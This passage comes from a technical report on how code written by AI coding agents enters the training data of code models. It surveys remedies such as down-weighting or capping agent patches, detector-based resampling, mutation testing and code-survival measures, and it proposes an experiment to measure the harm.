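where $w_i$ is the weight of patch $i$. If agents wrote 20% of the patches and each gets a weight of 0.25, their share of the total weight falls to 5.9%. This holds only if the patches are equally long. Claude Code's are usually much longer than people's, so a trainer would have to correct for length first. When the reward comes from tests, the trainer can use agents' tasks less often instead.

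A builder can also cap each agent's contribution, as Zhu and colleagues did for repositories. Without a cap, Codex's coding patterns could dominate the training set, because Codex has by far the most merged pull requests in LogicStar's count. Builders can also publish the agents' patches as a separate set, so that others can train with and without them and compare the results.

Labelling takes continual work because the traces that identify agents change. For example, Khosravani and Mockus found no `CLAUDE.md` files in their December 2024 snapshot, so a search designed then would not have looked for them. *Agent or Human?* leaves out Codex because its rules can't identify Codex's commits. Builders should also save a pull request's original commits and description, since combining commits during a merge often erases the agent's name.

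Khosravani and Mockus propose a standard line in each commit message to record AI involvement, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line that many projects already use to certify a contributor's right to submit code. This line would help with future code from developers who cooperate, but not with existing code.

### Resampling with a detector

The closest tested remedy is for ordinary text rather than code. Drayson and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to distinguish human-written documents from machine-generated ones. It was right 94.8% of the time on familiar kinds of text, and 86.1% of the time on unfamiliar subjects with text from GPT-4, which was not in its training data. They also adjusted its scores to better match the real probability that a document was machine-generated.

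In each generation, they pooled human text with text from earlier models and drew a new training set from the pool. If the detector gave document $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being machine-generated, its chance of being drawn was

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}$$

where $b$ is at least 1 and sets how strongly the draw favors likely human text. With $b = 1$, a document scored at 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one scored at 0.9. With $b = 2$, it is 81 times as likely. The same document could appear up to ten times.

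The researchers ran nine generations with GPT-2 and SmolLM2, using pools in which a third or a half of the text was human-written. Models trained on the whole pool got worse, while resampling kept performance roughly steady. After the ninth generation, perplexity was 1.5% to 7.4% lower with resampling in 11 of the 12 settings, and 25.7% lower in the other.

When half of the pool was human-written, models trained on resampled data even did better than models trained on the human text alone. That result is harder to interpret because resampling also drew 50% more examples than the pool contained. Both models were small, at 117 and 360 million parameters, and the researchers warn that the method may not work for code.

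The method would work on merged patches only if the detector separated human and agent code much better than current ones do. Suppose half of the patches are human-written, and the detector's average score is 0.45 for those and 0.55 for agents' patches. If every patch had its group's average score, the human share of the new training set would be only 55% with $b = 1$ and 60% with $b = 2$.

The scores would also have to depend on authorship rather than on useful traits that often accompany it. Xu and colleagues' detector relies heavily on comments, so it might remove well-explained human patches. A detector that underrates human work in less common languages would make those languages even rarer in the training set. Enough human code would also have to remain in the pool, or the trainer would repeat the same patches many times and the model might memorize them.

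### Checks that ignore who wrote the code

If the concern is bad code, a builder can look for it directly. The builder then doesn't have to work out whether a human or an agent wrote each patch, and careless patches from either are treated the same.

An agent can make the same mistake in its patch and its tests. To catch this, a person or a different model can write new tests from the issue without seeing the patch. For the username bug, someone who reads Django's list of validators might well test both, even if the agent had fixed and tested only one. The new tests may, however, require details that the issue never mentioned, a common fault in the tests that OpenAI audited.

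The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a related method for programming competition problems that come with solutions but no tests. The team built tests from cases where several solutions agreed, then checked that the tests accepted trusted solutions and rejected known wrong ones. They used this as a quality step in a production pipeline and did not run an experiment to measure how much it helps.

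Mutation testing checks the tests. A program makes versions of the correct code that each contain a small change, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that change. For the Django fix, one mutant would restore `$` in the ASCII validator and another would restore it in the Unicode validator. Tests that cover only ASCII names would catch the first and miss the second.

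The mechanical edits in Yang and colleagues' SWE-smith are essentially mutants, and about 60% of them broke no test. Some were probably harmless. In the Django fix, for example, changing `^` to `\A` makes no difference, so no test could catch it. A builder therefore shouldn't expect tests to catch every mutant.

Mutation testing mostly requires computing time. With 50 mutants per task and a two-minute test run for each, checking 10,000 tasks would take almost 17,000 hours on a single machine. Mutation testing can show which tasks have weak tests, but using it to select training data from agents' pull requests is only a proposal here.

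Review by a model from another family might catch errors that models from the first family would miss, but the evidence is mixed. Language models prefer their own style, which is a reason to use a different family, but Feng and colleagues' experiment with news summaries suggests that a stronger model isn't necessarily a useful judge. The Beam team used many open models to create and check its mid-training data so that no single model's quirks would dominate. This aim is sensible, but its benefit hasn't been measured.

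A builder can test a reviewer before relying on it by giving it correct patches and mutants known to be faulty. A reviewer that approves 95% of the correct patches and 90% of the faulty ones is barely worth running.

### Does the code survive?

Another proposal is to wait some months after a merge and give more weight to code the project has kept. Looking only at reverts would make little difference because they are so rare, as Khosravani and Mockus's figures for commits show.

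| Agent | Agent's commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted, same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

If Claude Code wrote 10% of a set of commits, removing every reverted commit would raise its share to 10.05%. The filter would improve the set a little, but it wouldn't reduce the agents' influence.

A builder could get a more detailed signal by measuring the survival of individual lines rather than whole commits. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compares what happened to agents' and people's code in 215 repositories that merged both. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines almost the same pull requests and, according to its subtitle, measurement choices determine the conclusion. One such choice is whether to count lines in generated files and in copies of other projects' code, which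 people don't maintain the way they maintain the rest of the repository. Another is whether to group Devin, which works largely on its own, with agents that a developer supervises.

Code can also survive because nobody uses it rather than because it is good, and in an abandoned project all code survives. A fair measure would compare a patch with other code of the same age in the same file or project. Waiting six months to see what survives also excludes the newest code, just as a date cut-off does. No experiment described here has trained a model on patches weighted in this way.

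### What dataset builders say they do

Recent reports describe filters for bots and generated files, but not for agents in general.

| Source | Stated filter | Step aimed at coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (Clean-PR) | Bot-like account names and certain words in titles | None, though some agents' account names may match |
| *daVinci-Dev* | "Bot-created" pull requests | Unclear, since the paper gives no rule |
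| Hugging Face (The Stack v3) | Markers of auto-generated files | None listed |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Auto-generated files, and repositories that are unpopular, inactive, duplicated or in a benchmark | None named in its account of code curation and mid-training |

Teams that don't mention a filter may have ignored the problem, filtered agents' code without saying so, or decided it was good enough to keep. An outsider can't tell which, and closed models are even harder to check. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cut-off date for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, so it's unclear how much of their data comes from the period when agents were common.

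Some standard filters may increase the agents' share of the training set. The Beam team removed repositories with no activity in recent years, which favors projects that agents could have worked on. The team also used language models to improve the reference changes taken from real commits, so a patch written by a person could enter training with a model's edits. A complete label would record both who wrote the original patch and what the builder's models changed.

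### The experiment that would measure the harm

Builders can properly judge these remedies only if they know how much agents' patches harm the models trained on them. Researchers could measure this by training copies of one base model on merged pull requests from the same repositories, with agents' work making up 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples.

*Will It Survive?* provides a starting point because it keeps only repositories with both agent and human pull requests. Only 816 repositories in AIDev contain both, and after further filters the study had 1,470 agent and 1,332 human merged pull requests. That might be enough for light fine-tuning but not for mid-training. A new collection could be larger, since AIDev ends in July 2025 and includes only a sample of human work.

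Within each repository, the researchers would match pull requests by date and kind of change. Agents' patches are often longer, and their length is one of the main ways they might do harm. Matching by length would remove that effect from the comparison, so it would be best to compare them both with and without that match.

Recent human examples may include unsigned agent code, so a second set of human code from the same repositories, written before mid-2021, would help. *Agent or Human?* found 1,224 repositories with human commits from both that period and 2023–24. If models trained on the old and recent human sets performed alike, it would be less likely that hidden agent code was distorting the result.

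For the second generation, each trained model would attempt new issues. Its patches that passed the tests and a review would replace the agents' share of the data, and new human patches would make up the rest. Training should restart from the original base model in every generation, as in Drayson and colleagues' experiment. The models trained only on human patches would serve as the control that Song and colleagues' experiment lacked.

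| Measure | How to take it | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | Hidden tests on problems newer than the base model's data | Fewer problems solved |
| Variety | Number of different correct solutions in 20 attempts at each problem | Fewer solutions |
| Security | Automatic scan, with each finding checked by hand | More confirmed weaknesses per changed line |
| Patch size | Lines changed on problems that all the models solve | More lines for the same fix |

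Five generations and four shares, with three repeats of each combination, would take 60 training runs. The repeats matter because chance differences can be large. If two models each solve about 30% of a 500-problem benchmark, the margin of error for the difference between them is nearly 6 points, before counting variation between training runs. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the margin somewhat, but the experiment would still need several benchmarks to detect a difference of 2 points.

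This design would measure the effect of training on agents' merged work as it exists, including the effect of any difference in the tasks people give to agents. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could take old issues with human fixes, have an agent solve the same issues, and keep the pairs in which both patches pass the same tests. They would train one model on the human patches and another on the agent's. The tasks, projects and tests would be identical, although no project would have reviewed the agent's patches.
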